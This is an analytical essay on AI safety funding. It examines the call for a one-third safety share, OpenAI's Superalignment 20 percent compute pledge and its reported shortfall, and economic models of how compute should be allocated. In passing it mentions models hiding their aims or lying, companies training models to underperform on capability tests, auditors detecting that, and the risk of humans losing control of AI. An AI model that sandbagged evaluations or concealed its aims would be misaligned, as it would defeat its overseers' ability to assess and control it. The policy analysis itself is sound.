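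The paper gives two hints about what work would count toward the one third. It emphasises problems that greater capability is unlikely to solve by itself, and it calls for researchers to work on them "with an eye toward powerful future systems". Ordinary product testing would often meet neither condition. But the paper doesn't make either condition a requirement, and its call for "ethical use" clearly includes harms that AI already causes.

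They chose that breadth deliberately, because they think present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions, which makes choosing between them a mistake. They have a point, since a method for discovering why a model rejects loan applications from one group might also help to show whether a model is hiding its aims. But a company free to choose which harms to study would probably start with research that also pleases customers or regulators, so a third defined this broadly could leave the hardest safety problems almost as poorly funded as before.

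### Whether researchers could use the money

A 25-fold increase would far exceed what the existing safety field could spend well. The number of technical safety researchers grew by roughly 16 to 26 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, and with constant spending per researcher, the field would take 14 to 22 years to grow 25-fold, even if capabilities spending didn't grow. A funder that tried to spend the money in two years would probably pay for a lot of weak research, or for existing research under a new name.

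Supporters can reply that most of the new researchers would come from machine learning and already know how to train and test models. The rapid rise in safety papers at the large conferences suggests that these researchers can change subject much faster than new organisations can hire. But they may not choose the most important safety problems, since hardly any of those papers were about control.

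Money can also pay for chips, which matter especially to university researchers. Semafor noted that technology companies were building enormous supercomputers, and that safety researchers who needed such machines would have to work for those companies. A public funder could spend a large part of a safety budget on computing for universities without first training thousands of people. That would make some of the most expensive experiments possible, though researchers would still need to come up with them.

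The *Science* version also suggests that governments could spend money before the field has grown by offering prizes or making advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it to an agreed standard. This approach works best when the buyer can describe success in advance. For instance, a government could promise to pay for a tool that identifies a model's lies in 99 percent of hidden tests. A contract for understanding what goes on inside a model would be much harder to write, because there is no agreed standard for a complete explanation.

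Bengio gave the main argument for not waiting. Insurance Journal reported him saying that investment in safety had to happen fast because AI was "progressing much faster than the precautions taken". If so, a gradual increase in funding could come too late, even if it wasted little money. A sensible compromise would be to commit the full amount early but release it as good projects appear. This would respect the call for urgency without forcing anyone to spend a third of the budget in the first year.

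### One share for everyone

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" calls for the same minimum of one third from companies building the most capable systems and from public agencies that fund universities. But it also says governments should concentrate on a small number of the most powerful systems and spare academic research and small, predictable models from unnecessary bureaucracy. If risk differs that much, it is odd to set the same minimum for everyone. A research council that mainly supports AI for weather forecasts creates much less danger than a company racing to build an autonomous agent.

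The best reply is that public funders have a different reason to pay for safety research. A company that discovers how to detect deception in a model pays for all of the research, but its competitors get much of the benefit, so companies will tend to do too little of this work. Universities and non-profits can do it with public money, and their researchers have no product to defend. On this argument, the share of a public funder's AI research budget that goes to safety should depend on how much companies leave undone, and it could be more or less than a third.

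A uniform share also leaves a public funder some flexibility, because the call applies to its whole budget rather than to each university or professor it funds. A research council could meet the target by giving equal funding to one institute that works only on safety and two that do no safety work. A company has less flexibility, because its safety researchers need access to the models that its other researchers are building.

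A company that moved a third of its budget to safety on its own might lose ground to rivals, and its investors might object. If every competing company moved the same share, none would fall behind the others for that reason. But the call was voluntary, so it didn't assure any company that its rivals would follow.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" also called on governments to make developers legally responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, partly to give them an incentive to invest in safety. Liability would encourage that spending without setting its share of the budget. Some companies objected that regulation would bring high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Russell replied in Insurance Journal that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies did. Neither the objection nor the reply addressed the one-third share,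 which would have required no new law.

### What followed

By late 2026, no major AI company or government appears to have committed to one third. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute dates from July 2023, before the call. Governments increased their spending on safety but didn't commit to a fixed share. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to an AI Safety Institute and a pilot programme that gave researchers computing power. Semafor judged in April 2024 that such measures fell far short of what industry was doing.

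The share of AI publications about safety changed little at first. ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, but the share was still about 2 percent because the rest of AI research was also growing quickly.

A different team, using a narrower definition, found that safety's share at the three conferences rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The call may have encouraged some of this work, but it can't explain the whole increase. The share nearly tripled in 2024, and ICLR, one of the three conferences, had closed submissions for that year in September 2023, before the paper came out.

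The best public figure for a leading company is Anthropic's estimate that safety received 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. If Anthropic kept its capabilities compute constant, it would have to increase its safety compute almost eightfold to reach the third that Hinton suggested. How far it is from spending a third of its R&D budget on safety is unknown, because it doesn't publish its spending on safety research.

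Suppose a company divided its money between compute and staff as Z.ai did, and gave safety 6 percent of its research compute, as Anthropic did. Even if all its researchers moved to safety, the safety share of the budget would be only 32.5 percent, just under a third. To meet the 2023 call, companies that spend much more on compute than on staff would therefore have to move a large part of their computing power away from capabilities, or buy much more of it for safety.

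## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023, more than three months before the call for one third, OpenAI promised part of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise came with the announcement of a new team called Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. People usually shorten the promise to "a fifth of OpenAI's compute for safety", which leaves out most of its terms.

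### What OpenAI promised

The promise appears twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in different words. In the opening paragraph, the company wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The promise has four parts:

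- The percentage is 20.
- The base is the compute that OpenAI had "secured to date", so anything it acquired after 5 July 2023 doesn't count.
- The period is four years, ending in July 2027. Only the later passage applies it to the compute. In the opening paragraph, four years is the time OpenAI gave itself to solve the problem.
- The recipient is "this effort" in the opening paragraph and the whole problem of superintelligence alignment in the later passage.

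People later argued about who was supposed to receive the compute. "This effort" comes right after OpenAI mentions the new team, so most readers would assume that the team was to get it. But OpenAI also called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected "many teams to contribute", which suggests that other teams' work on the same problem could count. Leike used both versions in a single sentence that month, in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), saying that the compute was for "this effort" and then rephrasing that as the effort of aligning superintelligence.

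OpenAI also said the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. That passage doesn't mention compute, but it makes it hard to argue that the 20 percent was meant for all safety work.

The team wanted so many chips because OpenAI aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. The team also planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it could detect the misalignment. Contributors to the announcement included Leopold Aschenbrenner, the source of the 300:1 ratio.

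Twenty percent would have been a very large allocation for such a small team. The team had about 25 people left when it ended, which would have been 6 percent of the staff even if OpenAI had still employed only the roughly 400 people Aschenbrenner counted in early 2023. When OpenAI made the pledge, Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). His remark left out what the 20 percent was a percentage of, as did many later versions of the pledge.

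### The team's ten months

OpenAI divided compute among its researchers in a budget that it reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team got far less than 20 percent from the regular budget and that the company's leaders routinely refused its flex requests.

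Kahn's article, published in Fortune on 21 May 2024, relies on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their OpenAI shares, or both. They said that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

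The sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said that the problems got worse after that, while one said that they had existed from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have intended to keep its promise and then let it lapse, but if the problems were there from the start, the company may never have put the 20 percent in its budget.

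The sources also said that the team had lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 compute for the team, the team would hardly have needed such an advocate.

A company short of chips has to turn down many requests, so the refusals alone don't prove bad faith. It would help to know how often OpenAI refused other teams, but Kahn gives no figures. The Superalignment team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

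Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned within days, then wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His posts are the best on-the-record evidence, and they support the anonymous accounts. But he didn't say how much compute the team had received or how much it had expected.

OpenAI then disbanded the team and assigned its remaining members to other work. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that the company presented this as moving the researchers into its wider research organisation. There is a reasonable case for that, since safety researchers may have more influence when they work beside the people who build the models. It also meant that people could no longer check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise by looking at a single team's compute.

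Less than ten days later, OpenAI announced in a blog post a Safety and Security Committee that would make recommendations to the board after 90 days. According to Fortune (2024), the company said in the same post that it was training its next frontier model.

When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, they emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work to make future ones safe. That may have been a sensible change of priorities, but the pledge was for research on future systems.

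### The letter to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. The first was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators cited the original announcement and Kahn's article, but their wording left out the 2023 base for the 20 percent and widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety.

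They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking if the answer was yes, and to say what percentage of its compute went to safety research only if the answer was no. OpenAI could therefore answer yes and respond in full without giving a number.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. The letter still referred to the resources that OpenAI "had secured", which the news report left out. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "always intended" the promise to cover safety work throughout the company rather than the work of a single team.

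Altman made the same point in a post when the letter became public. The table shows how the terms changed in just over a year.

| Statement | Share | Base | Period | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023, opening paragraph | 20% | Compute "secured to date" | None given for the compute | "This effort", just after the mention of the team |
| The same announcement, later passage | 20% | The same | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
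| The senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | None | Research on AI safety |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | At least 20% | Resources it "had secured" | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |

OpenAI's reply that the 20 percent wasn't only for the team doesn't contradict Kahn's sources, who said that the team never received anything close to that share.

A figure for the team's share of compute appeared in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation was mainly about whether people close to Altman thought they could trust him, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). A short summary from daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the team's share at only 1 to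 2 percent.

That figure fits Kahn's report, but the summary doesn't specify whether it is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of what it had later. Kahn's article also contains the words "1% or 2%", but there a source was giving an example of how little the promise might require in its first three years, not reporting what the team had received.

### A share of a past total

The same source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year. All three would be shares of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Many people understood the promise as a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI had at any given time. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported that the project would take a fifth of the company's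 compute power.

The difference between the readings grows quickly if OpenAI's compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that its compute triples every year and that its 2023 capacity could supply 100 units a year. If OpenAI reserves 20 units for alignment every year, their share of its total compute in year *n* is 20 percent divided by 3 to the power of *n* − 1. The table gives the units for alignment under each reading, with their share of total compute in brackets.

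| Year from July | OpenAI's total compute | 20% of 2023 capacity every year | 5% of 2023 capacity every year | 20% of current capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2024 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 2025 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 (20%) |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four years | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 20 (0.5%) | 800 (20%) |

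A promise of "20 percent" could therefore mean 20 units, 80 units or 800 units, a fortyfold range. Slower growth would narrow that range. If compute only doubled each year, 20 percent of the 2023 capacity would be 2.5 percent of the total in the fourth year and 5.3 percent over the whole period.

Delay also makes the pledge easier to meet. If OpenAI owed 20 units in total and used 2 in each of the first three years, it would have 14 left for the fourth. Those 14 units would be most of what it had promised but only 0.5 percent of its compute that year, so the company could supply them without noticeably slowing its other work. In the first year, the same 14 units would have taken 14 percent of its compute.

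The team needed chips early to work out how to build and test an automated researcher. OpenAI's research plan needed the most compute later, once there was such a researcher to run, so some delay in providing the compute would suit the plan. But OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, too early for it to use any compute that arrived in 2027.

A company can choose a fixed base in good faith. A fixed base gives researchers a definite amount to plan with and protects them if the company shrinks. A company that doesn't know how much compute it will have in four years also has good reason not to promise a fifth of it. But with a fixed base, the company commits to an amount of research, while most people who repeat the figure take it as a measure of how much the company values safety compared with its other work.

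The calculation also affects how bad the New Yorker's figure looks. If the team received 1 to 2 percent of the 2023 compute, it got at most a tenth of what "20 percent every year" would have required. If the figure refers to OpenAI's compute in May 2024, and compute was tripling every year, the company had about 2.5 times as much by then as when it made the promise. The team's 1 to 2 percent would then equal 2.5 to 5 percent of the 2023 amount. The upper end would match the reading of the pledge as 5 percent a year, but would still be far below 20 percent.

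### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

If OpenAI promised the compute to the team, the case that it broke its promise is strong. It announced the team and the compute in the same sentence and invited researchers to apply in the next, so people who joined could reasonably expect to use that compute. Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the 2023 compute. Although they could have had grievances against the company and may have relied on one another for some of what they knew, Leike publicly confirmed the shortage, and OpenAI didn't dispute in its letter what the team had received.

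The announcement doesn't guarantee compute to the team, though, and the four years don't end until July 2027. Defenders of OpenAI can argue that the company could still spend the full amount on superintelligence alignment elsewhere. This is technically true, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had published a plan for doing so and had not refused the requests of the team it had called its main research bet.

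OpenAI can break the promise even though it is vague. Others might disagree, and their best evidence is the source who told Kahn that there were never any clear metrics. But even the least demanding reading, 5 percent a year for four years, requires a total of one fifth of the compute that OpenAI's 2023 capacity could supply in one year. If OpenAI has used less than that on superintelligence alignment by July 2027, it will have broken the promise on any reading.

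Vagueness is also a weak excuse for OpenAI, because it wrote the promise. It could have told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent, and the senators gave it another chance to explain. In its reply, the company replaced "four years" with "multi-year", which made the promise vaguer.

OpenAI says that the commitment covers safety work across the company and that it continues to uphold it. This is partly plausible, because OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. Alignment research elsewhere in the company should count if it concerned systems much smarter than people. The claim that the commitment "always" covered safety in general is much harder to believe, because the announcement named superintelligence alignment as the purpose and described work on current models separately.

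If all safety work counts, OpenAI could easily keep a promise based on its 2023 compute. Anthropic's safety research used roughly 4 percent of its compute, judging by one week in July 2026. Suppose OpenAI gave safety the same share from July 2026 to July 2027, and its compute had tripled every year. If a year of its 2023 compute is 100 units, safety would receive 108 units in that year alone. A promise of 20 percent of 2023 compute would require only 80 units over all four years. OpenAI's statement could therefore be true even if safety never received close to a fifth of the company's compute.

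On the public evidence, OpenAI failed to do what most readers of the announcement would have expected. If its leaders refused the team's requests themselves, they must have known that it was short of chips. It is uncertain whether OpenAI also broke the literal promise, because nobody outside the company knows how much compute its other teams have used on the problem.

### What would settle the dispute

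The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal messages and budget papers from the weeks before 5 July 2023. If they show that leaders approved 20 percent for the Superalignment team, the company's later claim about what it "always intended" is false. If they show a plan to spread the compute across several teams, the claim becomes much more credible, at least for alignment research. If nobody had discussed how to calculate the amount, the promise was vague from the beginning.

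Records of the quarterly compute budgets and refused flex requests would show how much the team received, when the shortage began and whether other teams fared better. Testing OpenAI's claim that it is upholding the commitment would also require a description of each project it counts as safety and the compute each one used. A company-wide total wouldn't be enough, because most of that compute could have gone to work on current products.

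Even complete records would leave open some questions that the announcement doesn't answer, such as what OpenAI meant by "secured". The word could cover only the chips that OpenAI was already using, or also those that it had contracted to receive later. If contracts signed by July 2023 covered half of all the compute that OpenAI would use over the next four years, the pledged fifth would be a tenth of the company's total, five times the 2 percent in the table.

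The announcement also doesn't specify which uses of compute count. OpenAI expected teams to contribute to everything from new methods to "scaling them up to deployment", so it could try to count the compute used to run a safety method in a finished product. That amount could be large. Constantin reported that OpenAI's 2026 monitoring, which is separate from the pledge, adds about 20 percent to the compute for the work it covers.

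OpenAI also didn't say what would happen to compute the team didn't use. The unused part of a year's allocation might carry over to the next year or go to other projects. When OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, more than three of the four years remained, and the announcement had no rule for who should receive the remaining compute.

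## How large the safety share should be

Neither the call for one third nor OpenAI's 20 percent pledge came with a calculation. A very small model shows what such a calculation would need. Suppose a funder gives a fraction *s* of a budget to safety and the remaining 1 − *s* to capabilities, and wants to make this product as large as possible:

*s*^*a* × (1 − *s*)^*b*

The exponents *a* and *b*, both positive, describe how strongly results respond to resources. If *a* is 0.3, doubling safety's resources multiplies the safety term by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The terms are multiplied together because a system is worth little if nobody can control it or if it can't do anything.

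The logarithm of the product peaks at the same *s* and is easier to work with. It is *a* ln *s* + *b* ln(1 − *s*), and its slope is *a*/*s* − *b*/(1 − *s*). At the peak the slope is zero, so *a*(1 − *s*) = *bs*, which gives

*s* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The slope falls steadily as *s* rises, so this is a maximum and not a minimum.

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, the best share is 0.3/0.9, or one third. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, it is 0.2/1.0, or 20 percent. Only the ratio of the exponents matters, so in this model a one-third share for safety is best only if results respond twice as strongly to capabilities resources as to safety resources, and a 20 percent share only if they respond four times as strongly. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either exponent for AI.

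The current headcount ratio doesn't appear in the formula, because the best split depends on what resources would achieve, not on how people divided them last year. Two fields with ratios of 1:10 and 1:300 would have the same best share if their exponents were the same. The ratio only shows how far each field has to move to reach that share. Anyone defending the 1:28 ratio that Glass.ai found at four leading companies as the best split would have to claim that *b* is 28 times *a*. That may sound implausible, but the ratio doesn't show that it's false.

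With exponents of 0.3 and 0.6, a safety share of 6 percent achieves only 73 percent of the model's maximum, while a share of 20 percent achieves 96 percent and a share of one half achieves 95 percent. If the exponents are anywhere near these values, moving from 6 to 20 percent matters much more than moving from 20 percent to a third, so whether to go from 6 to 20 percent is the more useful question to debate.

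The exponents combine facts with values, so two people could agree on every fact about research and still want different shares. The exponent *a* depends on both how much safety knowledge an extra dollar buys and how much that knowledge is worth. Someone who thinks AI poses no danger would set *a* at zero and spend nothing on safety, while someone who sees no benefit in more capable AI would set *b* at zero and spend everything on safety.

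The model also leaves out dual-use research, rival companies and customers, who use a large part of the compute at any company that sells AI. In the model, the best share is the same for a budget of any size, but a safety problem that needs a fixed amount of work would take a smaller share of a larger budget. The model doesn't include time either, so it can't show whether a company should spend on safety now or just before its systems become dangerous.

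### A model with customers and a clock

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also accounts for the compute used to serve customers and for change over time. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company during a takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up their own development. The takeoff begins when AI can do all of the company's coding and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms the top human experts at nearly everything. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

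Compute has diminishing returns for both kinds of research. If the company halves the share of compute it gives to capabilities, capabilities research slows to about 71 percent of its earlier pace, and the takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since the company learns some things by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

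In Gan's model, the danger is that humans permanently lose control over AI. Half of this danger comes from the time a company spends with capable systems, and half from each step up in capability, however slowly the company takes it. Safety knowledge accumulates, and each addition reduces all later danger by the same proportion. With the numbers Gan chose, about eight months of learning at the 5 percent share halves the danger from a system of any given capability.

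A regulator then tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the company if the delay were longer.

#### Who gives up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to come from either customers or capabilities research. Taking it from customers gives them less service during the takeoff but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capabilities research slows progress, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each dangerous step. At the allocation Gan examines, moving a chip to safety from capabilities research therefore reduces danger by 25 percent more than moving one from customers.

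But slower research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. After the takeoff, the company no longer needs capabilities research and can offer that compute to customers. The more of it they could use at once, the more they lose with each month of delay. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff, it is better to take safety's compute from customers during the takeoff than from capabilities research. Below that threshold, capabilities research should give up compute too.

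Whether the compute for safety should come from research or from customers also depends on how much capabilities research already takes. If it takes more than 64 percent, a small cut delays it so little that research should give up the compute, no matter how much customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should fund more safety by slowing its capabilities work. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so the conclusion is less certain, because capabilities research alone may take less than 64 percent. Tom's Hardware estimates the share for training, research and internal use at 66 percent, just above the threshold.

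#### What the model produces

| How the company changes its allocation | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share, taken from customers | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Constant share, taken from capabilities research, if customers can't use more compute | 14.3% | 54.8% |
| Two stages, taken from customers | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, taken from customers | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

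The main result is in the last row, where the twelve-stage plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the plan lowers it to 14 percent. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total danger over the takeoff. The plan cuts *H* by a little under half in both cases, so the two results are the same finding applied to different starting probabilities.

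Gan took the starting probability of 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group gives the numbers "for the sake of example" and writes that it is "highly uncertain" about both the speed of a takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It guesses that good regulation could reduce the 75 percent to about 40.

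Gan sets the model's most important number, the rate at which safety research reduces danger, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would produce the same 40 percent reduction. But the 40 percent was the AI Futures Project's illustrative guess about a regime of continuous risk assessment, not a pause. Gan calls this use of the guess a modelling choice and says that matching it doesn't validate the model.

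The model also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff, for example because the final system, if still under control, helps to align its successors. When Gan lets danger continue afterwards in one test, a constant rule that meets the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25 percent. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore depends on a long list of assumptions and is not a sound estimate of what safety research would achieve.

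A safety share of 14.8 percent is the largest constant share the regulator can achieve by taking 11.5 percent of services from customers. Gan chose the 11.5 percent, so 14.8 percent is not the best share in any general sense either. The model's formula for lost services also gives the loss at other shares. If capabilities research keeps half of the compute, customers lose about 18 percent of their services during the takeoff at a constant safety share of 20 percent, about 25 percent at a share of 25 percent, and about 39 percent at a share of one third.

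At that last price, not all of the compute should come from customers. Gan finds that once the permitted loss exceeds about 30 percent, it is cheaper to take more from capabilities research, even if customers could use every chip that research later frees. In this model, a company that gave a third of its compute to safety would therefore have to slow its capabilities work as well.

#### Constant shares

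One of Gan's results counts against using a fixed percentage, and another supports it. The best constant share leaves the probability of catastrophe nearly 7 percentage points higher than the twelve-stage plan does, for the same loss of services. What the company learns early protects it at every later stage, and customers lose less when chips are taken from them early, because the models they are using are still weak.

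The "early" period takes up most of the takeoff. The twelve-stage plan lowers the safety share to 5 percent by the time half the gain in capability has occurred. On Gan's timetable, that is about month 15 of 18, because progress is slow at first and then very fast. The last three months contain the other half of the gain and three quarters of the danger, but by then it is too late to learn much.

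One argument for a fixed percentage is that a regulator loses little by choosing it before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities, including that safety research might be more or less productive, or that its results might lose value on stronger models. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, a constant rule chosen in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule a fully informed regulator could choose. The comparison covers only constant rules, so a fixed percentage still loses the 7 points from timing.

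In the other three cases, which involve dual-use research, the difference grows to as much as 5.9 points. When safety compute also speeds up capabilities, customers lose less than the regulator expected, so an informed regulator would have required more safety. This regulator would therefore gain more from learning how much safety research advances capabilities than from learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive.

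### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require leading companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities. The group offers these numbers as examples and doesn't derive them. It suggests imposing the requirements at about the point where Gan's takeoff begins, when AI can do all of a company's coding.

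Such a rule would reverse the usual ratio by giving safety five times as much compute as capabilities. Safety would have a quarter of all compute and five sixths of research compute. At Anthropic, in one week of July 2026, safety had about 6 percent of research compute. Even under the OpenAI pledge or the call for one third, capabilities would have had more compute than safety, unless a large part of the total had gone to something else.

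Much of the proposal's effect would come from the customers' minimum, which is meant to slow capabilities research while letting companies keep earning money from their existing models. A company could get around it by asking an outside customer to generate training data with the company's model and send the results back, so the AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. A minimum of 100 percent would amount to a pause on training new models.

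To count research towards the safety minimum, companies must publish its code and results. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety from capabilities research, because companies know more than the regulator and most projects serve both purposes. Requiring publication reduces the incentive to pass off capabilities research as safety research, since a company that did so would fund the research alone but share the benefit with every competitor.

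A company that had to publish all its code might keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes some exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design. It would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to about 25 percent once the rules led to real safety progress. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to non-profits that work on safety.

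Gan's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much these minimums would slow capabilities research. If its share of compute fell from 50 percent to 5, capabilities research would run at about 32 percent of its earlier pace with the same models and total compute. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. This dual-use benefit would raise the pace to about 45 percent of the earlier one, undoing a noticeable part of the slowdown.

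### The comparison with nuclear power

Comparisons with other industries seem to offer a way to find a number without guessing at exponents or takeoffs. A November 2026 proposal would require companies to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety once their models reached a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many tests. The argument for it is based on the role of safety in the cost of nuclear power plants.

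It is hard to put a single figure on safety's share of a reactor's cost, because much of the equipment both produces power and prevents accidents. The containment building and the emergency cooling system are there for safety. But the control rods adjust the reactor's output as well as shutting it down in an emergency, and the main cooling pumps carry heat to where it makes steam while keeping the fuel from melting. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion, of which $1.5 billion pays for equipment used only for safety and $3 billion for equipment that does both jobs. Safety's share is 15 percent if none of the dual-purpose equipment counts, 30 percent if half of it does, and 45 percent if all of it does. A figure of 25 percent falls within that range, but so do many others.

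Like a share of compute, a share of costs can rise without anyone becoming safer. If safety accounts for $2.5 billion of a $10 billion plant and the builder halves all the other costs, safety's share rises from 25 to 40 percent, although the plant has the same protection.

The comparison holds in some respects. An accident at a reactor or with an advanced AI system could harm people who never bought anything from the company, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. A rule that applies to all competitors also keeps any one of them from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety. Nuclear power shows that a government can make an industry bear heavy safety costs for decades. Critics of nuclear regulation would say that these costs stopped countries from building plants that would have replaced coal, and an AI rule could likewise delay useful technology.

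The comparison fails because most of a nuclear plant's safety cost pays for equipment that engineers already know how to design, such as a containment building, while a company that gives 25 percent of its compute to alignment research may not find a solution. The nuclear figure is more comparable to the cost of running known protections, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its riskiest work, than to a research budget.

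Nuclear regulators also make their decisions in a different order. They first decide which accidents a plant must withstand, and the cost of meeting those requirements then determines safety's share of the budget. No one requires the builder to spend a fixed share, such as a quarter, on safety. Aviation regulation similarly limits risk rather than setting a share of spending. The AI Futures Project notes that the American regulator limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. Following the example of these industries would mean copying their requirements rather than the percentages that resulted.

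The proposal's trigger is an index score, which measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ in how well they attack computer networks or hide their aims. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold fell within that interval, Google could argue that its model hadn't reached it.

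Companies could also train their models to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project, which also suggests using the index, thinks auditors could detect this by training a copy of the model on the relevant tasks and looking for signs of deliberate underperformance. The project would use the measurements to adjust the minimums gradually. This avoids the sudden jump created by a single threshold, which would require a company that devotes 6 percent of its compute to safety to find uses for four times as much safety compute almost overnight.

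### An amount instead of a share

Governments can also decide how much to spend on a safety programme without comparing it with other spending. For example, the American research organisation RAND used break-even analysis to test whether a $10 billion national programme on the trustworthiness, safety and security of AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026).

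When economists can't estimate how much a programme will reduce risk, they can use break-even analysis to calculate how much it would have to reduce risk to be worth its cost. The table applies this method to a $10 billion programme whose only benefit is to make one disaster less likely. The losses are invented, and the calculation is much simpler than it would be in a full study.

| Loss from the disaster | Reduction in its probability needed to break even |
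|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |

A reader who doubts that research could make a disaster 10 percentage points less likely may still find 0.1 points believable. The method therefore helps people who disagree about the risk see whether their disagreement affects the decision. It doesn't require a headcount, a definition of capabilities research or a total budget.

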